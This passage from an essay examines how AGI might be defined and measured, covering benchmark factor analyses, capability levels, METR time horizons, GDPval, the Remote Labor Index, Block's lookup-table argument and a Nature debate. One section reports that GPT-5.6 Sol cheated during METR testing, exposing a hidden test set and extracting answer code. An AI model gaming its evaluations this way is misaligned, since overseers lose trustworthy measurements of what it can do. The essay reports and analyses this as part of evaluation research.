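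The "fall" in his title is less certain. The factor accounted for 92% of the differences among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77% among seven released in the following six months. He thinks the companies had stopped following one recipe and begun to specialize. He may be right, but a different seven models could have given a different figure. Benchmark saturation could also contribute, because when several models score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are small and partly luck, which weakens the correlations. Models released after September 2024 show signs of a second factor that separates long reasoning from breadth of knowledge, but he had complete results for only four of them and says he can't confirm the second factor.

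Krakauer also claims that models trade one skill against another, because the correlations left after removing the general factor are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. His method would produce almost exactly this average even without a trade-off. His five benchmarks count nearly equally towards the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its scores. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks and similar amounts of variation left in each, the average correlation has to be about −0.25, so the average is no evidence of a trade-off. Particular pairs may still be informative, such as school arithmetic and advanced science, which have a strong negative correlation.

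There is reasonable evidence of a general factor among models and much weaker evidence that it is declining. We can infer less about AGI from this factor than its name suggests. In psychology, the general factor describes how abilities vary together across a population, so even a population of very weak systems could have a strong general factor. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 100 on Krakauer's scale only because it was among the best of his 19 models.

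A general factor also can't reveal a gap that all the models share. If every model scores zero on storing new memories, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. None of Krakauer's five benchmarks tests hearing or memory over several days.

A general factor in models may also have different causes from g in people. Researchers still disagree about whether g in people is a single capacity or a summary of many overlapping processes. For models, Krakauer lists explanations that have no close parallel in human testing. Companies train their models on much of the same text, aim for better results on known benchmarks, and build each model to improve on the last. A better check on the human battery would be to give all of it to many models and see whether the narrow tests form the same ten groups they are supposed to form in people. Ilić and Gignac's result suggests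 that they might not.

### Why use people as the template?

Even if every test of human ability worked on machines, they could miss kinds of intelligence that people don't have. Burnell and colleagues say that some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to machines, and that machines will probably have abilities that don't fit the list. Machines already have some such abilities, including perceiving the world by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and producing images directly. Krakauer would rather drop the single idea of general intelligence and map the many dimensions along which people, animals and machines differ.

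A template can also depend on the assumption that a mind is a single unit. A hundred simple programs, none of which remembers or understands much, might together be able to run a research laboratory. A tester who switched off the connections between the programs to isolate the system's "own" memory would find almost none.

Hendrycks and colleagues use people as their reference because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Human testing also provides a century of data and thousands of tasks that nobody designed to suit a particular AI company. Hendrycks and colleagues claim to define only human-level AI, not every possible form of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues are similarly cautious, describing their list as a starting point that they expect to revise.

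This is a good answer as long as people treat a failure as much weaker evidence than a pass. In the earlier example, an evaluator started with a 10% belief that a system was AGI, and a failure cut this to 0.6% because a real AGI would pass 95% of the time. Suppose instead that many AGIs would have unfamiliar minds, so that a real AGI would pass a battery of human tests only half the time, while 1% of other systems would pass. A failure would then lower the evaluator's belief only to about 5%, but a pass would still raise it to about 85%.

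## Do measures of capability and paid work avoid the problem?

A company that wants a machine to prepare its accounts can give it the accounts and check the result, without knowing whether repeating digits backwards shows the same thing about a machine as about a person. Capability definitions are meant to allow this kind of direct check, and economic definitions add a measure in hours or dollars. Both avoid arguments about how a machine thinks, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as doing them.

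### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, compared nine definitions of AGI in *Position* (2023) and drew six principles from them. They argue above all that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. For example, they leave out consciousness because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine.

Their other principles say that a definition should:

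- cover both the range of a system's abilities and how good they are;
- leave out physical tasks but include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help;
- count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it;
- use tasks that people value outside the laboratory;
- describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finish line.

The stages depend on how a system compares with people who have the relevant skill.

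| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue was exceptional but narrow. A general system gets the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. ChatGPT wrote competent short essays but was weaker at mathematics and at getting facts right, so the group classed it as an Emerging AGI in September 2023. They thought Competent AGI was closest to many earlier definitions of AGI.

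No person qualifies as a Competent AGI, because no one matches the median professional in most skilled fields. A good tax lawyer, for example, is far worse than the median radiologist at reading scans and than the median Finnish translator at translating Finnish.

Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. They left open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning, should be required. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%. The required share can change a system's rating. A system that beats the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks is a Competent AGI if "most" means a majority, but only an Emerging one if it means 90%.

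The group wanted a "living" benchmark that testers would keep adding tasks to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that there is no procedure for deciding how the levels or the benchmark would change, and that certification would remain tied to the company that wrote the framework. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality itself should come in degrees, and they propose five.

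Like Chollet's definition, theirs can't ignore a system's history completely, because it includes learning new skills.

### Task length as a scale

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI models on a scale that doesn't rely on percentiles. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR records how often a model completes each task and fits a curve of its success rate against the time a skilled person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

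Suppose a model completes 84% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 30% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this doesn't mean the model works for four hours. It might finish a four-hour task in minutes.

It also doesn't mean that anyone can rely on the model for four-hour tasks. An employer might want an 80% success rate, which the model reaches on the same curve only for tasks of about 25 minutes.

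### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, because the model often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test set. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

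| What METR does with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

All three rows describe the same model doing the same tasks. To see how the gap can get so large, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, with 4 honest successes, 6 honest failures and 10 cheating attempts. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Such differences become larger when converted into time horizons. In the earlier example, the success rate fell by only 20 percentage points when the tasks became four times as long, so a modest change in the success rate on long tasks can greatly change the task length at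 which the model succeeds half the time.

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Discarding them could also overstate the model's ability. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, this would remove many tasks that it would otherwise have failed.

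How to score cheating depends on what the score is for. If an employer has forbidden shortcuts, a cheated task is a failure. Someone worried about what the model *could* do has less reason to accept the 11.3-hour figure, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had tried. But counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Longer tasks would help narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't settle how to score a model that finds the answer key. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester who words the tasks differently might get a different time horizon.

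### From tasks to projects to jobs

METR's tasks all involve software, but OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital, for a total of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment.

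Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. When the benchmark launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the expert's or better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

Parity is a score somewhat above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good workers tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above this, though two human graders' preferences agreed only 71% of the time.

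GDPval falls far short of testing whole jobs. Each prompt contains all the context the model needs, and the model cannot ask questions or respond to feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context. They also left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The tasks take an average of seven hours, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) puts the median for the 220 public ones at 2.34 hours.

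*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses entire freelance projects instead. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include animations, floor plans and video games. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the freelancer.

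When the index launched in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a record that still stood in July 2026. A ranking of 10 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). An undated ranking from Scale Labs, which helped to create the index, has matching scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra but doesn't list Fable 5.2, so the top score is less certain.

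Better models may not account for the whole increase. Brand and Burnham say that the first systems had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out. The newer setup is a fairer test of what current AI can do, but the change makes scores harder to compare over time.

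Judging the work is difficult too. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and untextured. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human evaluators. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be good enough for tracking progress.

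The center also tried to calculate time horizons for these projects, but found that the method didn't work because success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects took people longer. Models struggled with some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art that would have taken a person hours. An eleven-hour horizon on METR's software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how models would do on other work that takes people eleven hours.

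An AI that scored 100% on the index still might not be able to replace a freelancer. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude work that requires a team or contact with the client. A freelancer has to find the client, work out what she wants, and revise the work when she dislikes it. Brand and Burnham expect that when AIs score high on these benchmarks, professionals will spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

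### What is "most economically valuable work"?

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both meant to measure such work, but in February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Depending on which benchmark they used, someone could have said that AI already matched people at most of this work or that it could do almost none of it.

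Even with a complete list of work, "most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and AI outperforms people at the first two kinds of work in this table.

| Kind of work | Workers | Hours per week each | Hourly wage | Total weekly wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and finance | 20 | 45 | $80 | $72,000 |
| Office support | 35 | 20 | $25 | $17,500 |
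| Care and construction | 45 | 40 | $25 | $45,000 |

AI outperforms people at 55% of the jobs and at work that earns 67% of the wages, but at work that takes up only 47% of the hours. It therefore meets the definition if we count jobs or wages, but not if we count hours. If the definition leaves out physical work, and we treat care and construction as physical, AI outperforms people at all the remaining work.

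In the first Remote Labor Index results, two models ranked differently by the number of projects they completed than by the projects' dollar value. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth more, at $1,180 compared with $858. GDPval uses wages to choose its occupations but then takes the same number of tasks from each, so an occupation with a large wage bill counts no more than one with a smaller wage bill. Its 44 occupations are about 5% of the 831 that OpenAI considered, but workers in them earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

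The word "outperform" sets no limit on cost. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, and half the projects had cost $200 or less when people did them. An AI that did a slightly better job than a person for ten times the price would outperform the person in quality, but few clients would hire it.

AI can also be economically useful without being autonomous or even very reliable. Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes her one hour. If half the attempts are usable and she does the other tasks herself, she spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours per task. She saves time as long as more than one attempt in seven is usable. Such an AI could add a lot of value while falling far short of the charter's "highly autonomous systems".

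Automation also changes which work is valuable. Suppose AI learns to do work that accounts for $60 of every $100 in wages, and competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%. If people buy the same amount as before, the automated work now costs $6 and everything else still costs $40, so the automated work makes up only 13% of the total. The AI is no less capable, but measured at current prices, it no longer does most of the valuable work.

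Upwork shows signs of such changes. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a UCLA study of 49,610 freelancers between 2021 and 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Education, ratings and job history became less useful for predicting which freelancers would get hired, and hourly rates became more useful. Other events in those years may explain part of this. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets, so some kinds of work may be gaining value.

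One solution is to fix the list of work and its prices at a given date. Mazeika and colleagues do this for one of their measures. It calculates how much less the original set of projects would cost if a client used AI wherever it was cheaper and good enough. A fixed list gives a stable test, but passing it shows less about generality as the economy changes. When most people worked on farms, good enough farm machines could have outperformed them at most valuable work without having any general intelligence.

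Mazeika and colleagues similarly point out that people who once did calculations for a living could retrain for other work, but calculators couldn't do those new jobs. An AI that could do *all* current remote work, without having trained narrowly for the test, would probably have many of the same general skills as people, and so could learn new jobs as they appeared. This argument seems plausible to me only if the AI can do nearly all remote work, because a collection of narrow skills might be enough to do most of it.

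Some valuable work is unpaid, such as looking after one's own children, even though a nanny earns a wage for doing the same things. Morris and colleagues object to the charter on similar grounds, because creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value. They also warn against requiring actual economic results, because the law might bar a system from a job it could do. The reported profit clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft has this weakness.

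### Are narrower claims easier to test?

AI companies address narrower questions in their safety policies. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of some dangerous or disruptive ability that call for stronger precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

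A rough measurement can be enough when a model is far below the threshold. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Despite this wide range, METR could still conclude that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors in terms of automating AI research.

The range for GPT-5.6 Sol was too wide for this. METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement was reasonable, but it depended partly on information from the company whose model was under review. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says it didn't change any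 conclusions as a result.

Anthropic's threshold is easier to test than AGI in one important way: it is defined by an effect, so nobody has to decide whether composing music or comforting a friend should count. A high score on a single kind of task may not be enough to meet it. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time needed to develop a new model. An AI that wrote all the code instantly would cut the total time to 60%, making the pace about 1.67 times as fast (1/0.6). To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up other parts of the work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

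But a tester would still need a measure of the pace of AI development, and benchmark scores and perplexity could show different rates of progress. The tester would also have to work out how much of any increase was due to AI. If a company doubled its pace after buying three times as many chips, the tester would need to know how fast it would have gone with the same chips and no AI help, which nobody can observe directly. Staff could estimate this by doing some projects with AI and similar ones without it, but short projects might not show whether the increase would last.

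A company could cross this threshold with specialized tools that nobody would call AGI. This is not a flaw in a safety policy, because faster AI development requires the same precautions whether or not the systems behind it are general.

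## Are the problems specific to form-centric definitions?

Capability definitions of AGI let people test a system without knowing how it thinks. A safety team can ask, for example, whether AI has doubled the pace of research. People who favour these definitions can therefore argue that testing for AGI only looks hopeless because others keep trying to find out how systems think. They are partly right, but a claim about what a system can do covers many tasks that nobody has tried, and knowing how the system works helps in judging those.

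In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) contrasts two attitudes to intelligence. Some philosophers treat it like a cold. A boy can fake the symptoms to get out of school, because a real cold also has a hidden cause, the germ. Other people treat intelligence like fluency in Italian. If a man has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is faking fluency, because speaking like that is what fluency is. Form-centric definitions treat AGI like a cold, while capability definitions treat it like fluency in Italian.

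### Block's machine

Form-centric definitions have one problem to themselves. Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, so a tester who sees only the behaviour can't be sure which process produced it. The philosopher Ned Block took this to its limit in 1981, with a detailed version of the machine that looks up every reply in a table. The argument of Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, goes roughly like this:

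1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
2. A very large team with unlimited time could therefore list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could use this list. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin exactly as this one has, picks one at random, and types its next sentence.
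4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything the interrogator might type in that hour.
5. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its replies.

Most people accept the fifth step at once, but it needs careful reading. Block defends it with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at the same time, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply back to the first, and so on. Spectators who see only one board will think he is a genius, but once they know his method, his moves are no evidence that he can play chess.

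Block says this reasoning doesn't imply that every machine's intelligence belongs to its designers. If engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems, the results are the machine's own, much as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to develop it. But if his table-reading machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating a pun that one of the programmers wrote for that exact conversation.

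Language models fall between these two cases. Nobody at OpenAI wrote Astra's replies, but millions of people wrote the text it learned from. A model that repeats a joke from that text is doing what Jones did. But if it solves a problem that nobody had solved, it can't be copying the solution, although it may be combining methods it has seen. Most of its output is probably partly copied and partly new, and readers often can't tell from the reply alone how much was copied.

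Block's conclusion is also weaker than a form-centric definition of AGI needs. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to decide on that basis that they were not intelligent. His argument rules out at least one way of producing sensible behaviour as intelligent, but leaves open how many other ways would count. Subasioglu and Subasioglu require five features of a system's organization, and they need a separate argument for each feature.

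### A table larger than the universe

Block himself considers the obvious objection that nobody could build such a table. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, then there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

A table of all possible conversations would outgrow the visible universe long before the conversations reached an hour, even if each one took up only a single Planck volume, the smallest volume that physicists consider meaningful. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, because so much of each word is predictable. At 200 words a minute and five characters a word, that is about 17 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times every second. After 37 seconds there are more than 10^184 of them, which is roughly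 the number of Planck volumes in the visible universe.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber tightened the estimate by considering that a machine also has to fetch each reply in time, and no signal can cross the table faster than light. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the test length needed to rule out such a machine at no more than a few seconds.

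Block answers that the table only has to be logically possible. If "intelligent" *means* "able to converse sensibly", then even an imaginary machine that converses sensibly without intelligence refutes the definition, just as an imaginary married bachelor would refute the usual definition of "bachelor" if anyone could coherently describe one. Shieber accepts this but denies that it matters to a tester, who needs to know only whether an unintelligent machine could pass the test in the world as it is.

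A defender of behavioural tests could also amend the definition to count a system as intelligent if it converses sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that the new clause is about what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has conceded his main point. He is right, but the defender loses little by conceding it. If machines that break the clause can't exist, a tester can establish that a system satisfies it by talking to it for a few minutes.

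Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, attacks the fifth step instead. Suppose that scientists write a program that fully models a human mind. A second program could then convert it into a table by working out in advance its reply to every possible input. We couldn't attribute the table's replies to a team of witty programmers, because there wouldn't be one. McDermott concludes that if the original program was intelligent, we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table is too. Block could answer that the thinking took place while the second program was filling in the table, just as a printed table of logarithms does no arithmetic but records arithmetic that somebody did earlier. I doubt that this dispute has an agreed answer, which is a reason not to rest a test for AGI on the fifth step.

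A smaller version of Block's machine is harder to dismiss. Real people misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people wouldn't need the full table. Block suggests a fairly small set of stored conversations combined with tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber's limit applies only to machines that work purely by memorizing, so it doesn't rule out this mixture.

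A comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, signed by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, applies Block's example to language models. According to the comment, Block's example proved that an unintelligent system could produce the right output, and language models have now proved that such a system needn't be bigger than the universe. The second claim assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question under dispute. Block's table can't settle that question, because language models are not tables. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds about 10^13 bits, while a table of every possible conversation lasting just ten seconds would need about 10^50 entries.

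### Looking inside

If a model isn't looking up whole conversations, it must be doing something more general, and the useful question is how general. For example, suppose two programs add numbers below 1,000. One looks up the answer in a table of all million sums, and the other adds the digits in each column and carries. Both are always right, so no test within that range can distinguish them. Anyone who read their code would see the difference, and could predict that only the second would work on four-digit numbers.

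Evidence from inside a language model could serve the same purpose. To test an explanation of how a model reaches its answers, researchers can record the numbers it computes along the way, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. If they found that a model solved a class of problems by a procedure that doesn't depend on having seen similar ones, this would be good evidence about how it would do on problems outside the test. Such evidence would also help show when a model gets the right answer by an unintended rule, as o3 sometimes did on the ConceptARC puzzles.

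This has limits too, because a researcher who studies a procedure on some inputs has to infer that the model uses it on others. A form-centric definition also requires the tester to decide whether the process, once identified, is the right kind. Block said that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he couldn't say much about what this richness was. Nobody has since supplied a theory that most researchers accept. A tester could therefore have a complete description of how a model works and still not know whether it satisfied a form-centric definition that requires "genuine understanding".

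Subasioglu and Subasioglu avoid that difficulty by requiring features that a tester could look for, such as a single knowledge structure that the system revises without retraining. They define mimicry in a similarly checkable way, as producing the outward signs of a capacity without the mechanism it normally requires. They accept that a mimic, by this definition, could be more useful than the real thing. But someone still has to establish which mechanism a capacity "normally requires", and people are the only example they have.

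### A capability also reaches beyond the test

People who adopt a capability definition can ignore these problems when they say what AGI means, but not when they look for evidence that a system has it.

Philosophers call a property like brittleness a disposition. A glass is brittle if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, whether a system can do most cognitive tasks depends on what it would do if given each one, and nobody will ever give it more than a tiny fraction of them. Block made the same point about conversation. One successful conversation might be an accident, so passing the test doesn't prove that a system could handle whatever else the interrogator might have said.

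Shieber uses statistics to answer the worry that a system could pass a test by accident. A monkey at a typewriter could produce one sensible conversation by luck, but each further sensible conversation makes luck a less plausible explanation. This argument works well when the tester draws tasks at random from everything the definition covers. A tester can never quite do that for AGI, because there is no list of all cognitive tasks to draw from.

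Suppose a tester draws 200 tasks at random from a large bank, and a system completes 190. The system's success rate on the whole bank is then probably between 91% and 98%. But suppose the bank represents only 70% of what the definition covers, because nobody has found a good way to test the other 30%. Even if the success rate on the bank is exactly 95%, the rate over everything the definition covers could be anywhere from 67% to 97%. Drawing another thousand tasks from the same bank would hardly narrow this range.

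We fill such gaps without noticing when we test people. An examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour and licenses her to drive for the next fifty years, in cities the examiner has never visited. This is reasonable because the examiner knows a lot about human drivers, including that someone who can handle an unfamiliar roundabout today can usually handle another one tomorrow. We know much less about which abilities go together in machines, as the essay-writing model that couldn't spell "door" showed.

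Maudlin's comment is more convincing here. In a grocery store, he says, a quick glance is enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a tree. But someone who knew that skilled people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, would be right to want a closer look. How a system came to behave as it does is relevant evidence, and using it is not biased. Someone who favours a capability definition can accept all of this, and would add only that imitation fruit meets her definition if it is just as good to eat and keeps just as well.

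Failures need interpretation as well. Block distinguishes a disposition to act intelligently from the *capacity* to do so, because someone who is paralysed, or who has decided to play the fool, keeps the capacity without showing it. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may still be able to. Another may fail with one set of instructions but succeed with a better one, or with a harness that lets it keep its earlier reasoning. Nobody can try every reasonable set-up, so a tester who says that a model *can't* do something has to argue that none of them would have brought the ability out.

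### The dispute in *Nature*

These gaps between behaviour and ability are central to an argument that began in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. They are a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist who also works on language models, and a specialist in data science and philosophy.

They start from the accepted view that humans have general intelligence, although no human can do every cognitive task and all of us make mistakes. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for UC San Diego, they look for breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They don't require perfection, a humanlike mind or a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, communicated almost entirely through text and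 synthesized speech, and this did not make him any less intelligent.

Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third, since hardly any human reaches it.

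Their best argument is that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, since we can't look inside their heads to verify it. Daily Nous quotes the article: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." A critic can explain away any one result, but it is harder to explain away conversation, olympiad problems and working computer programs all at once, unless a single explanation covers them all.

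*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*, argues that developers train models on benchmarks or on artificial data that closely resembles them. It argues that the resulting systems do well under test conditions but worse in settings that differ only a little. If so, the models' many successes have a common cause other than general intelligence.

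How much an evaluator should learn from several passed tests depends on whether false passes are independent. Suppose she starts with a 10% belief that a system is AGI, an AGI would pass each of three tests, and 30% of other systems would pass any given one. A single pass raises her belief to 27%. If false passes are independent, only 2.7% of the other systems pass all three tests, and three passes raise her belief to about 80%. But if the same 30% of systems pass every test, because the same kind of training prepares them for all three, the second and third passes add no evidence and her belief should stay at 27%. Chen and colleagues' argument requires the evidence to be at least fairly independent, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues dispute.

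The reply cites some good evidence for this from a medical study in which models stayed accurate after the researchers removed key inputs, yet became unstable after small changes to the questions. This is close to a direct demonstration of a false pass, because a model that gives the right diagnosis without the information the diagnosis depends on must be getting its answer from somewhere else, perhaps from patterns in how examiners write questions.

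Another of their examples is less persuasive. In a study of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources, the two often classified sources the same way but used different criteria. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that similar behaviour can hide different processes. But overconfidence is itself behaviour, and the researchers detected it by asking for more than a classification. The example is a better argument for more thorough tests than for the view that behaviour can't settle the matter.

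They also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years and a finding that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because firms take years to reorganize around a new technology and the studies, which date from 2025 or earlier, don't cover the models of late 2026. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for the same complaint, but its top score has risen rapidly, which is a reason to expect the complaint to weaken.

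Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that their opponents have weakened the original meaning of AGI, and they point to Legg and Hutter's formula as a widely cited statement of it. That formula is a pure capability definition, which gives full credit to any process that achieves goals in enough environments. By that standard, a difference between human and machine processes can be evidence that a model will fail at something, but it can't disqualify a model that doesn't fail.

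Chen and colleagues also have trouble with definitions. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to them, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous, complains more specifically that they begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later call it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve controlling a body. An alien that talked to us only by radio might well be intelligent, but it might not be able to do almost everything a human mind can do.

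They also write that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. This is obviously right about chess, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, other things being equal, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently someone learns. No benchmark result could settle this disagreement, because it is about how to define intelligence.

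Events since February favour Chen and colleagues' view of what the models can do. Astra did well on private games with no instructions, a kind of novelty that critics had said models couldn't handle, although practice on similar games may explain part of the result. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that the cascade doesn't establish reliability, since a model can win an olympiad medal and still botch a freelance job that an ordinary professional would finish. I think the evidence is now strong for broad ability but not for humanlike dependability across that breadth. The two sides never agreed on which of these "human-level intelligence" requires.

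### Bad instruments

So far I have mostly assumed that a test measures what its name suggests. A review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, cited in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), gives little reason for confidence in that assumption. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or none. For slightly less than half, the developers reported no evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

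The missing step is to choose one meaning of the term before writing any questions, and to check the test against that meaning afterwards. A software engineer and a psychologist may both want to test "mathematical ability", but they need different tests, because the engineer wants to know whether a model will get the invoices right and the psychologist wants to know whether it makes the same mistakes as people. If they skip this step, both will get a number called "mathematical ability" without knowing how to use it.

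Branford and Kraft go a little too far when they conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless". A developer who reports no validation may still have made a good test, and even a poorly understood benchmark can show that one model is better than another at its questions. But claims about AGI need much more evidence than a ranking. Researchers examined 20 sets of general-knowledge questions and found that several had too many about men and Western places. A model could do well on such a set and still do rather poorly on questions about most of the world.

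Contamination can also inflate scores. If 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks were in a model's training data, and the model passes all of those and half of the other 60, it scores 70%, but it would score 50% on new tasks. Outsiders can't correct for this because they don't know which tasks the model was trained on.

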